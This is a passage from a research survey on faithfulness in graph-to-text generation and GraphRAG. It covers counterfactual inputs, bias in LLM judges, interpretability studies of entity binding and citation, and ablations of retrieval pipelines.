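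Sometimes a model used its own knowledge instead of the input. When a counterfactual input dated the Battle of White Mountain, a famous defeat in Czech history, to 2013, Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, although the prompt told it to keep every date exactly as given. The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born. The small model Tiny Aya received a triple giving "PIENAP" as Austria's short name and wrote that Austria was officially the Republic of Austria, in the heart of Europe.

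These cases show that a model's memory can override the input, though the averages suggest that this is rare for this kind of data. Two of the three involve things a model is likely to know well, a major battle and a country's name, so counterfactuals about famous subjects might produce more such corrections.

### Telling models to trust the data

An explicit warning did not help. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with an added paragraph telling the models that some inputs contradicted common knowledge and that they should treat every triple as authoritative, without correcting, hedging or refusing. The average score changed by −0.012. Almost half the texts were identical to the earlier ones, and about 89% received the same score.

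The original prompt already told the models to use only the triples and to preserve all values, so this result shows only that a second, more explicit instruction added nothing. Llama 4 Scout, the model behind the White Mountain error, had the largest drop of the nine, with its average falling by 0.188. According to the paper, however, the largest score changes came from formatting in Upper Sorbian, such as separators copied from the triples, so even that drop is weak evidence about conflict.

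### How a judge can create the effect

Kochelka and colleagues had a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, score the same texts. The counterfactual penalty was 0.177 points in DeepSeek's scores, more than three times the penalty in Kimi's. With DeepSeek as the only judge, they would have had a much stronger case that false data makes models less faithful.

To choose between the judges, the researchers scored 540 texts themselves and used them to refine the judges' instructions, then scored 108 new texts as a test. Their measure of agreement counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, and 1 is again perfect. Kimi's agreement with the human scores was 0.712 on the first set and 0.711 on the second. DeepSeek's fell from 0.555 to 0.350, even though the researchers had tuned the instructions using DeepSeek. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human scores (0.776 and 0.755) but was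 too expensive to run on everything.

A judge can be wrong in a way that looks like a fault in the writer. Let $H$ be the average score people would give to texts of one kind, $J$ the judge's average, and $b = J - H$ the judge's leniency. The penalty a researcher measures is then

$$J_{\text{counterfactual}} - J_{\text{factual}} = (H_{\text{counterfactual}} - H_{\text{factual}}) + (b_{\text{counterfactual}} - b_{\text{factual}}).$$

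If the judge is equally lenient towards all the texts, the last bracket is zero and the measured penalty is right. If it is more lenient towards texts about true facts, a penalty appears even when the texts are equally faithful. More than 80% of DeepSeek's scores on the first set were within a point of the human ones, but an overall agreement figure like this doesn't show whether the disagreements are concentrated in one group.

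Kimi had this bias too. On the texts with human labels, its scores were 0.35 points too high for factual inputs and 0.16 too high for counterfactual ones. The difference of 0.19 is almost four times the penalty in Kimi's scores on the full set. It can't simply be subtracted from that penalty, because the labelled sample was deliberately filled with poor texts, but the true penalty could easily be zero.

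It isn't clear why DeepSeek was harsher. When the researchers told it which inputs were deliberately false, its scores for counterfactual texts rose by about 0.25 and those for factual texts stayed the same. This suggests it had been marking down false statements despite instructions never to penalise implausibility. But its agreement with people fell, and when asked to identify the counterfactual sentences, it classified 45% of them as factual.

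In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) had a similar problem with passages of text. They found that conflicts with a judge's own knowledge made it grade free-text answers inaccurately, and they switched most of their tests to multiple choice.

### Which errors the models made

Kimi also sorted the faults it found into categories. The table gives the percentage of texts with each fault for inputs labelled factual, counterfactual and fictional, in that order. The writing model assigned these labels itself, so they are often wrong.

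| Error | Two large models | Three small models |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation | 0.4 / 0.8 / 0.7 | 2.9 / 2.9 / 2.6 |
| Wrong relation | 0.7 / 0.7 / 1.3 | 5.2 / 6.1 / 4.1 |
| Wrong entity or value | 0.6 / 0.7 / 0.6 | 2.1 / 3.4 / 4.7 |
| Missing fact | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.4 | 9.7 / 8.1 / 7.1 |
| Unsupported information | 0.6 / 0.7 / 0.6 | 3.6 / 7.2 / 12.8 |

Model size mattered far more than the supposed truth of the input. The medium-sized models fell between the small and large ones, with reversed relations in 1.3% to 1.8% of texts and wrong relations in 1.5% to 2.2%. Only unsupported information from small models rose steeply, and that rise is hard to interpret. Tiny Aya labelled 78% of all inputs fictional, compared with 20% and 1% for the other two small models, so the last figure in each small-model cell mostly reflects Tiny Aya.

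Most of the paper's examples are unrelated to disbelief of the input facts. One model reversed the roles in a triple in which Ferdinand d'Este voices the cartoon character Rákosníček. Another attributed Slovakia's 15 ministries to Slovenia, probably because the names are similar. Qwen3.5 122B reported the date a foundation stone was laid but omitted that the stone belonged to the National Theatre in Prague. Gemma 4 31B described a man whose field was neurology as a neurologist.

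The counts depend heavily on the judge. For large models writing up inputs they believed counterfactual, Kimi flagged unsupported information in 0.7% of texts and DeepSeek in 10.7%. The categories also don't include fusion, a false link between two supplied facts. A judge could file a fusion error under "wrong relation" or "unsupported information", so the experiment can't show whether false data makes fusion more or less common.

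### Answering questions from wrong facts

Wrong facts do far more damage when a model has to answer a question. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested this with GRACE, a benchmark built from Wikidata. It pairs each question with four versions of the supporting graph: the original, one missing a fact on the path to the answer, one in which the facts leading to the answer point to the wrong entity, and one with both the right and the wrong facts. The question stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the graph.

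The prompt allowed the models to use both the graph and their own knowledge. Pham and Tran checked each answer against real-world facts, then calculated the score as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer counted as zero.

| Facts in the prompt | Qwen3.5 35B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| One missing | 37.3 | 31.7 |
| Wrong | −63.9 | −19.1 |
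| Correct and wrong together | 46.5 | 41.8 |

Both models did worse with a wrong or incomplete graph on questions they had answered correctly without one. When the graph was wrong, Qwen answered only 8% of these questions correctly and 72% incorrectly, while Llama answered 12% correctly and usually declined to answer. When the graph was missing a fact, each model answered only about two-thirds of them.

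Qwen did no better when the false facts were implausible. In 101 of the 675 wrong graphs, the false answer was George Washington, the default in the program that built the graphs. One of these graphs listed him as a child of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. Qwen scored −73.3 on this group, compared with −61.7 on the other wrong graphs.

These results don't contradict the Czech and Slovak ones. In both experiments, the models mostly went along with the data in the prompt. Someone who asks for a faithful write-up wants exactly that, so a sentence making George Washington the son of Fela Kuti would get full marks. GRACE counts the same behaviour as an error because the person asking wants the truth. Pham and Tran show what this means for a system that always treats its graph the same way. If a share $\pi$ of the graphs are right, its average score is

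$$S(\pi) = \pi S(1) + (1-\pi)S(0),$$

where $S(1)$ is its score with right graphs and $S(0)$ its score with wrong ones. With Qwen's figures, the result is below zero when fewer than about 48% of the graphs are right. At that point, a system that never answered would do better.

Models can also be less faithful in question answering when a passage conflicts with their prior knowledge, even if the instructions are clear. Sun and colleagues gave models passages that agreed or disagreed with this knowledge and varied the task. Disagreement made almost no difference when the task was to copy out the sentence containing the answer. When the models had to answer from the passage alone and ignore their prior knowledge, every model did worse if the two conflicted. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 dropped by about 31 percentage points when the passage was implausible. When GPT-5.2 was instead told to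 rely only on its prior knowledge, its score fell from 89.2% to 33.7% if a plausible passage disagreed.

Writing up triples is probably closer to copying than answering a question is. The prompt contains every name and date the text needs, and the model doesn't have to decide which ones are right. A question can lead the model to recall an answer of its own that conflicts with the one in the graph. This difference would explain why Kochelka and colleagues found so little conflict, although the two studies used different models and data. It also suggests that the risk grows when a system has to choose an answer and write a paragraph around it at the same time.

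Pham and Tran's system has the model write separate notes from memory, each with an estimate of its reliability, before it answers. When the graph was wrong, these notes raised Qwen's accuracy on questions it could already answer correctly from 8% to 67%. An answer that silently replaced the graph's fact with the remembered one would count as an unsupported addition by the standard of faithfulness. The system avoids this by giving both facts, in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y."

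## Studies of what happens inside the model

The counts and experiments described so far compare a model's input with its output. They show that models sometimes attach a fact to the wrong subject, as when one attributed Slovakia's ministries to Slovenia, but they don't show which step of the computation failed. Researchers can look for that step by reading and changing a model's internal states. Most of this work concerns binding, which is how a model keeps track of which facts belong to which subject.

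To write correctly what Ann loves after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie," a model must associate Ann with pie rather than jam. A model writing up triples about several people must likewise match every job, date and prize to the right person.

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention lets a token's vector take in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, but never from later ones. The vector for the last token of a question must end up holding enough information to pick out the answer.

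### Three ways to find the right pair

Suppose the text lists four people and their favourite foods, ending with "Tim loves tea", and the question is "What does Tim love?" Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three ways in which a model could find the answer:

- The positional mechanism registers that Tim is in the fourth pair and takes the food from the fourth pair.
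- The lexical mechanism looks for the food bound to the word "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that leads straight to the word "tea".

Earlier research, which used short lists, had found mostly the positional mechanism. A model needs something like the reflexive mechanism to answer the question "Who loves tea?" Tim comes before tea in the text, and a token can't attend to later ones, so Tim's vector can't record that he loves tea. The vector for "tea" can hold a pointer to Tim, and when "tea" appears again in the question, the model can use that pointer to find the name.

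Normally all three mechanisms give the same answer, so the output doesn't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished them with an interchange intervention. They ran the model on two prompts, copied the last token's vector from the second run into the first at a chosen layer, and let the first run finish. They designed the prompts so that each mechanism would then give a different answer.

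| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

After the copying, the model still has the first prompt's pairs to choose from, but the vector used to choose among them comes from the question about Ann. If that vector encodes "second pair", the model will answer "jam", because Joe's jam is second in the first prompt. If it encodes "the food bound to Ann", the model will answer "ale". If it holds a pointer to the word "pie", the model will answer "pie", although in the first prompt the pie is Pete's. If the copied vector makes no difference, the model will still answer "tea".

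"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the model might have finished its search before the copying, and the vector might have contained the answer itself. To test this, the researchers replaced Ann's pie in the second prompt with cod, which doesn't appear in the first prompt. When they copied the vector at the usual layer, the model didn't answer "cod", so the vector must have held a pointer with no target in the first prompt. When they copied it one layer later, the model answered "cod", which also rules out the explanation that the model can't name foods missing from its prompt.

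### What happens with twenty groups

The main experiments used 20 groups of two or three items, in sentences such as "John performed rock music on the piano". Position alone decided the answer for the first and last groups, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list. Many of the other answers for the middle groups matched none of the three predictions. These clustered around the position encoded in the copied vector and became rarer with distance from it, so a vector encoding "tenth group" could produce an item from the ninth or the eleventh.

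The lexical and reflexive signals each pick out a single group, and the model relies on them more where position is vague. The researchers described the mixture with a formula that gives each group $i$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to, and the $w$ terms are weights fitted to data. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The curve is wide in the middle of the list and narrow near the end. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of only one group. The formula's predictions scored about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, against the probabilities that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave to the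 possible answers. A version using only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than assuming that every group was equally likely (0.50).

The same pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks. They also padded shorter lists with filler to match the length of the 20-group lists, and found that the number of groups mattered more than the length of the text.

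These results suggest that different causes of misattribution should produce different patterns of error. Suppose a prompt lists 20 employees of Norvik Lab, each with a job and a prize. If errors come from imprecise tracking of list position, a model that gives the tenth employee the wrong prize should usually take it from the ninth or eleventh. Errors should also be rarer at the ends of the list and more frequent in longer lists, and shuffling the employees should change which ones get mixed up. If errors come from similar names, as they probably did with Slovakia and Slovenia, the same people should get mixed up whatever the order.

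The neighbour errors appeared after the researchers had planted conflicting signals in the model, so the experiment doesn't show that such errors are common. Without any intervention, the model was right 98% of the time in one set of tests, and when two of the signals agreed, it consistently chose the right entity. The risk may be greater when the sharper signals, lexical and reflexive, fail. In another test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made one of these signals refer to something that wasn't in the list, and the model relied on the vaguer positional signal instead. A question that uses a different name for someone than the records do might have a similar effect, but they didn't test that.

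These tasks also differ greatly from verbalisation. The model had to supply only one word from a list of templated sentences, whereas a model writing a paragraph from triples has to find many items in turn, decide which to mention, and keep track of what it has already written. The pattern persisted when the sentences were worded differently or had some filler between them. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. WebNLG's graphs are too small to show whether the findings extend to verbalisation, and if all the triples in a graph describe the same person, there is no neighbouring entity whose facts the model could attribute to that person by mistake.

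### Binding errors without intervention

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied binding errors that models made on their own. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, then gave 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. Across 16 models, accuracy ranged from 11% for the smallest, Pythia 410M, to 98% for Qwen2.5 14B. Guessing among the eight words at random would give 12.5%.

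The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct word from a model's vector. Across 14 models, the probe was right an average of 32% of the time when the model answered wrongly. The other two models made too few mistakes to measure. So in some cases the correct pairing could still be read from the model's vector even though the model had given a different word.

Ravulapalli and colleagues tested whether that information could change the answer by pushing the vector towards the word the probe had read. This raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models on a version of the task with six pairs. Random pushes of the same size corrected far fewer errors. In the worst case, the method also made about a third of the previously correct answers wrong.

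If the same is true of verbalisation, some misattributions come from a failure to use a pairing that the model has already computed, and presenting the triples more clearly might not help. However, both the task and the models are very different from current practice, and even Qwen2.5 14B, an older model, made few mistakes with eight pairs. The wrong answers could still be used to test the neighbour prediction, by sorting them by their distance in the list from the correct word and checking whether adjacent pairs account for more of the errors than chance would predict.

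A triple has a relation as well as two entities, so a model writing from a graph also has to keep apart several facts about the same person. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) examined how Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B do this. In one of the study's texts, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The researchers found that the vectors for the four cities form something like a grid, with one direction corresponding to the person and another to the relation. When they moved a vector along the relation direction, the original answer became less likely and the answer for the next relation became more likely. Disturbing vectors along the grid made the models much less accurate, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect.

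Similar relations lie close together in this grid. In another text, the cells for "works as" and "serves as" were close together and far from those for jobs the person hates. This suggests that a model might confuse Jose's birthplace with his home more easily than with his employer. Saying that he lives in Austin would be a misattribution. But Dai and colleagues didn't count such errors, and their texts were synthetic. In real documents, they found the grid only when the text resembled the examples they had used to locate it.

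### How a model decides to cite a source

Some retrieval systems have the model mark the source of each claim, so it must also match claims to sources. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) used interventions to study what makes Llama 3.1 8B add a citation. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with a single document, which either contained the answer or stated an unrelated fact, and told it to cite the document only if it was relevant. They then copied internal states between the two runs and measured whether the model was more likely to produce an opening bracket, which would begin a citation, or a full stop.

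Much of the decision whether to cite the document depended on the name "Uganda" appearing in both the document and the question. The model processed the name in the document, then carried information about it to the same name in the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, copying the model's internal state at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may cite a document because it mentions the right entity, whether or not the answer came from that document.

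That would matter for a graph, where many triples share a subject. If a model wrongly wrote that Tomas Berg had won the Hale Prize, it might cite the triple about Berg's employer only because it contains his name. The citation would then make the misattribution look supported.

The experiment doesn't quite establish this. The unrelated documents had the same type of relation as the relevant ones but different entities, so the entity's name was the most obvious cue for the model. A better test would use a document about the right entity but the wrong fact, such as Uganda's population. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much the answer and the citation depend on the same computation.

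They showed that the parts of the model they had identified affect citation. Amplifying these parts by a factor of 1.2 restored over 90% of the missing citations, and damping them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On harder questions with several documents, amplification raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

### Two scores for graph question answering

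The study closest to GraphRAG is *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* by Li, Han and colleagues (2025). They asked Llama 2 7B to answer 5,000 questions about films and gave it 20 triples with each question, including the ones needed for the answer. The model replied with names only. They labelled a reply as a hallucination if it didn't match the correct answer and shared too few words with it.

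Their first score, Path Reliance Degree (PRD), measures how much of the model's attention goes to the triples that connect the question to the correct answer. Let $S$ be the tokens of the triples on the shortest path between the two, and $\bar S$ all other tokens. When the model produces answer token $i$, attention head $h$ in layer $l$ gives a share $\alpha_{l,h,i,S}$ of its attention to the path and $\alpha_{l,h,i,\bar S}$ to everything else. With $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and a set $A$ of answer tokens,

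$$\mathrm{PRD} = \frac{1}{L\,H\,|A|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i\in A}\left(\alpha_{l,h,i,S}-\alpha_{l,h,i,\bar S}\right).$$

The two shares add up to 1, so the median PRD of 0.727 means that about 86% of the attention went to the path.

The Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) measures how closely the answer resembles the supplied facts inside the model. Let $\mathbf{h}_t$ be the vector for answer token $t$ near the top of the model, and $\mathbf{g}_i$ the average vector the model produces when it reads triple $i$ by itself. The triples are those on the path and the most relevant of their neighbours. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

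$$\mathrm{SAS} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i \cos(\mathbf{h}_t,\mathbf{g}_i),$$

where the cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way.

Wrong answers had a slightly higher PRD than correct ones (by 0.18 standard deviations) and a lower SAS (by 0.60). Li and colleagues take this to mean that the model focuses on a shortcut through the graph and then reverts to its parametric memory. A follow-up, *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), repeated the analysis with questions that need two triples to answer. The table groups the answers by whether they scored high or low on each measure.

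| PRD | SAS | Wrong, one-triple questions | Wrong, two-triple questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% |

The shortcut explanation fits the two-triple questions better than the one-triple questions. For a one-triple question, the shortest path is the triple containing the answer, so the model should attend to it. Among one-triple answers with a low SAS, those with a high PRD were wrong half as often as those with a low PRD. For two-triple questions, the relationship was reversed.

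The link with SAS is also hard to interpret. The triples used for comparison include those containing the correct answer, so a reply naming the right film will tend to resemble them. A low score may therefore result from a wrong answer rather than cause it. In the follow-up, Li and colleagues report checks that they say rule out simple word overlap as the explanation. SAS also can't show whether attention or the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, failed, because it uses a vector near the top of the model that combines the output of both. Li and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a measure of the feed-forward layers.

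Both studies only observed the models' states. Li and colleagues never made attention more or less concentrated to see whether errors followed, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed a vector and found that the answer changed. The 2025 paper describes the two patterns as drivers of hallucination, but the follow-up describes its own evidence as correlational.

The researchers also trained a classifier that uses the two scores to detect wrong answers. The next table gives its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

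| Information used | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PRD | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SAS | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Both scores | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Both scores and six features of the text | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Most of the classifier's success depends on the six text features, which include the answer's length and its number of commas. The paper doesn't report a result for those features alone, so it isn't clear how much the internal scores add. The follow-up attributes almost the same figures, 0.83 and 0.85, to the two scores alone, which contradicts this breakdown. A live system also couldn't calculate either score as defined, because finding the shortest path requires knowing the correct answer.

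### Traces of omitted entities

Binding experiments reveal little about omission, because the prompt always calls for an item and the model always gives one. In *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024) studied omission directly in texts that BART had written from WebNLG and Wikidata triples. BART has an encoder, which reads the whole input, and a separate decoder, which writes the text. In one example, the graph listed Istanbul and Turkey as the places where Nurhan Atasoy lives. BART left out Turkey and changed her name to "Guran Ataturk".

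Faille and colleagues tested whether the encoder had already lost the missing entities. They replaced one entity at a time with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the encoder's representation of the graph changed. Replacing a weakly encoded entity should change it little. In 68% of graphs, replacing an omitted entity changed the representation less than replacing the entities that BART had mentioned, compared with 50% expected by chance. On WebNLG subjects that BART hadn't seen in training, the figure was only 52%.

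A trained probe did better, distinguishing omitted entities from mentioned ones with 77% accuracy, with both groups weighted equally so that guessing would score 50%. It was still right 74% of the time on entities that BART mentioned in some texts and omitted in others, so it wasn't merely recognising names that BART tends to omit. With a randomly initialised encoder, accuracy fell to 49%.

The researchers also tried four ways of choosing each next token. The sets of entities that BART omitted overlapped by 53% to 63% on average, so the omissions depended only partly on how it chose tokens. These results suggest that some omissions begin before the model starts writing, but they don't prove it, because nobody strengthened an entity's faint trace to see whether the entity came back. The trace might be faint because the entity adds little information, as Turkey does once the text has mentioned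 Istanbul. The result also may not carry over to today's chatbots, which have no separate encoder.

### Testing the mechanisms on real paragraphs

Binding errors are a plausible cause of misattribution, and faint traces could explain some omissions, but neither explains invented connectives well. In "Ana Ruiz won the Hale Prize for her work at Norvik Lab", the model has bound both the prize and the lab to the right person but invented the link "for her work at". The binding tasks could not produce this error because every possible answer is an item from the list, and Li and colleagues' model returned only names. The more likely source is a habit of phrasing learned in training, like ChatGPT's "survived by", which none of these studies tested for.

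The method that van Dort and Heuss used for citations could be adapted to look for it. Researchers could write two prompts, only one of which contains a triple giving Ruiz's work at the lab as the reason she won the prize. They could compare the probabilities the model assigns to "for" and "and" just after "Ana Ruiz won the Hale Prize", then copy internal states between the two runs to find where the gap between those probabilities arises. If "for" is more probable even without the triple, they could check whether that depends on the relations or on the particular names.

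To study misattribution, researchers could give a model invented records about 4, 8 or 20 people, with the same relations for each person, and ask it to write them all up in ordinary paragraphs. They would repeat this with the records in different orders and mark every fact given to the wrong person. For each error, they would take the model's state just before the wrong word and replace it with the state from an ordering in which the model got the same fact right. If this corrected the fact, and states from unrelated points in the text didn't, the researchers would have located the error inside the model. They could then test whether position caused the errors by checking whether the wrong facts came mostly from neighbouring records.

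In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), a true fact about one country, such as Japan's capital, competes with the answer to a question about another, such as China's. The researchers study this competition by switching off selected attention heads. Doing the same while a model writes a paragraph could test whether the heads that let a competing fact into a one-word answer also cause misattributions in longer text.

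## Experiments on complete retrieval systems

When a retrieval system gives a wrong answer, the model that wrote the answer may have copied its input correctly, because earlier components can also introduce errors. These components extract facts from documents, decide which names refer to the same entity, and choose what to retrieve. Some systems, including the one by Edge and colleagues, also use a model to write reports summarising the facts. The answering model receives any errors in those reports in the same form as correct facts.

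### Replacing model-written reports with templates

Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GraphRAG*, built a similar system and changed one part at a time. It has seven stages:

1. Extract triples from the documents.
2. Build a graph, merging mentions that have the same identifier in a reference database.
3. Divide the graph into communities.
4. Write a report on each community.
5. Split the reports into chunks of up to 100 tokens, each headed by its report's title.
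6. Retrieve the ten chunks that best match the question.
7. Have GPT-4o answer from those chunks.

The researchers wrote two sets of 384 questions. The biomedical questions are about which chemicals cause which diseases and are based on 1,500 medical abstracts. The encyclopedic questions are based on 4,051 Wikipedia articles. People had already marked the triples in both collections, so most of the tests could skip the first stage and start from a graph that matched the annotations.

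A third of the questions ask for everything linked to one entity, such as the platforms for a video game. Another third ask what two entities share, such as the diseases that two drugs both cause. The rest follow a chain of two links, as in "What did the person who has Emily Brontë as a sibling write?" Every question has at least two correct answers, and the score is the share of them that the system names:

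$$\text{answer recall}=\frac{\text{correct answers named, over all questions}}{\text{correct answers, over all questions}}.$$

In one version, GPT-4o-mini wrote each report as a title, a summary and a list of findings. In the other, a fixed template listed every entity in the community with its type and a dictionary definition, then every triple in the form "head | relation | tail". The table gives percentage answer recall, averaged over the three question types, for three ways of dividing the graph.

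| Communities | Biomedical, model | Biomedical, template | Encyclopedic, model | Encyclopedic, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters, as in Microsoft's system | 11.7 | 24.4 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Neighbourhoods (an entity and its direct links) | 33.5 | 56.7 | 26.5 | 26.7 |
| Single triples | 24.7 | 28.6 | 22.4 | 25.3 |

The templates did better in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 23.2 points. They also took only seconds to write the reports for the large clusters, while GPT-4o-mini took 46 minutes for the biomedical reports and almost ten hours for the encyclopedic ones.

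The graph, retriever and final model were the same within each pair. The gap therefore comes from the reports, and some of the damage happened before GPT-4o began to write.

Errors in the graph also mattered. The next table shows the results when GPT-4o-mini extracted the triples as well. All rows use neighbourhood communities.

| Triples from | Reports from | Biomedical | Encyclopedic |
|---|---|---|---|
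| Human annotators | Template | 56.7 | 26.7 |
| Human annotators | GPT-4o-mini | 33.5 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Template | 28.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 16.9 | 19.7 |

On the biomedical questions, using the model for extraction did slightly more harm than using it for the reports, and using it for both left less than a third of the original recall. Only 38% of the biomedical relations that GPT-4o-mini extracted matched the annotations, and 11% of the encyclopedic ones did. Some of the unmatched relations may have been true, because the model could use relation types that the annotators had not used.

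### Why the templates did better

Nishida and colleagues say that the model's reports often left out important facts or added irrelevant or invented ones. Omission is a plausible explanation for the biomedical results. One of the single-link questions has 60 correct answers, and a summary of a drug with dozens of side effects would naturally name only a few. The proportional gains from templates also fit this explanation, since they were largest where a report had the most facts to leave out. On the biomedical questions, templates multiplied recall by 2.1 for large clusters, 1.7 for neighbourhoods and 1.2 for single triples.

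However, the study doesn't test the explanation directly. Its error analysis covers the extraction of triples and doesn't count omissions or inventions in the reports. The researchers chose recall as the score because the annotations are incomplete, so an extra answer might be correct. Recall doesn't penalize false answers, so it can't reveal inventions either. An invented fact could still lower recall by misleading GPT-4o or by taking up space in the ten chunks, but the figures don't show whether that happened.

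The templates also had the advantage of including dictionary definitions from sources such as DBpedia and a medical vocabulary. The paper's description of the model's input mentions entities, relationships and any lower-level reports, but not definitions. If GPT-4o-mini didn't receive them, the templates contained information that the model couldn't have included. The templates' titles may also have helped. Each title consisted of the names of the three best-connected entities in the community and headed every chunk, which may have made it easier for the retriever to match a chunk to a question about one of those entities.

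Retrieval did improve on the biomedical questions. With neighbourhood communities, the retriever found 70.4% of the needed triples, up from 58.8%. This measure counts every triple in a retrieved chunk's community as found, even if the chunk doesn't mention it. The improvement therefore means that the retriever chose better communities. A search-friendly title or definition could explain that even if the model's report had omitted nothing.

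The results for single triples also suggest that omission doesn't fully explain the gain from templates. A report on one triple has only one relation to leave out, yet templates still gained 3.9 and 2.9 points. GPT-4o-mini had to write a title, a summary and several findings from a single fact, which resembles the overlong requests discussed earlier. It may have padded the report, but extra definitions or easier retrieval could also explain the gain.

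The near-tie on encyclopedic neighbourhoods needs a different explanation. A Japanese summary of the work, *グラフベース RAGの知識構造化に関するモジュール別検討* (西田, Munne and colleagues, 2026), breaks down the scores of four systems by type of question. On encyclopedic questions that require following two links, each system named less than 1% of the correct answers. These questions have 66 answers on average, and one has 2,264, far more than ten short chunks can hold.

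Those questions pull down the average, but any gain on the other two types must still be small. If recall on those questions stayed near zero with both kinds of report, a 0.2-point rise in the average means a rise of about 0.3 points on the other two types. The retriever also did equally well with both kinds of report here (74.3% for the model's and 74.1% for the templates). One possible reason for the similar results is that the model's reports on these small communities kept nearly all the facts. Another is the templates' layout, which put all the definitions before the triples. After the split into chunks, the retriever could pick a chunk of definitions that contained none of the triples GPT-4o needed.

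GPT-4o-mini is an old and inexpensive model, and a better one might write fuller reports. Nishida and colleagues tried three others, but each model extracted the triples as well as writing the reports. On the biomedical questions, Llama 3.1 70B did best with 21.1%, compared with 16.9% for GPT-4o-mini. The paper compares these scores with the 56.7% for templates, but the templates were filled with the human annotators' triples. (One passage says those triples came from small trained models, but the paper's results table contradicts this.) The fairer comparison for GPT-4o-mini is with the 28.0% that templates scored on the triples it extracted.

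The templates' output is closer to a database listing than to prose, and GPT-4o still had to turn it into an answer. The experiment is therefore evidence against adding an extra rewriting step before the final answer when questions ask for lists of names. It provides little evidence about broad questions, such as what the main themes of a collection are, which Edge and colleagues designed their reports to answer.

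### When two entities share a record

A graph built from documents also depends on entity resolution, or deciding whether two mentions refer to the same thing. *Less is More* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. Software first sorts the entities into groups of likely matches to avoid comparing every pair. Within each group, it matches entities whose names, descriptions or neighbours are similar enough. It then picks one entity from each set of matches, appends the others' descriptions to it, and moves their relations to it.

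Let $\phi$ be the rule that assigns each mention to a record. Merging changes every triple as follows:

$$(s, r, o) \;\mapsto\; (\phi(s), r, \phi(o)).$$

Suppose the documents mention two people called Ana Ruiz, a physicist at Norvik Lab and a novelist who won the Hale Prize. If $\phi$ maps both to the same record, the graph contains (Ana Ruiz, employer, Norvik Lab) and (Ana Ruiz, award, Hale Prize). A model then writes "Ana Ruiz works at Norvik Lab and won the Hale Prize." A faithfulness check finds no error, because both facts match the triples and the sentence adds no link between them. Yet the sentence gives the novelist's prize to the physicist. In the biography of Dick Hanley described earlier, the model itself mixed up two men whose details were in separate passages. Here the mix-up is already in the graph, so a more careful model would still repeat it.

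Merging can also hide the evidence that there were two different people. When the combined description gets too long, Zheng and colleagues have a model summarise it. The original descriptions might have shown that one Ruiz was a physicist and the other a novelist, but a summary could turn them into a single physicist who writes novels.

Failing to merge two records causes the opposite problem. If the graph has separate entries for "Ana Ruiz" and "A. Ruiz", and only the second has the prize, a search for the first will miss it. The answer then omits the prize, even though the model used everything it received. Zheng and colleagues say that Microsoft's GraphRAG and a similar system, LightRAG, rely on simple string matching, which misses abbreviations, translations and typing errors. Their method removed about 40% of the entities and relations from such graphs, and question answering improved.

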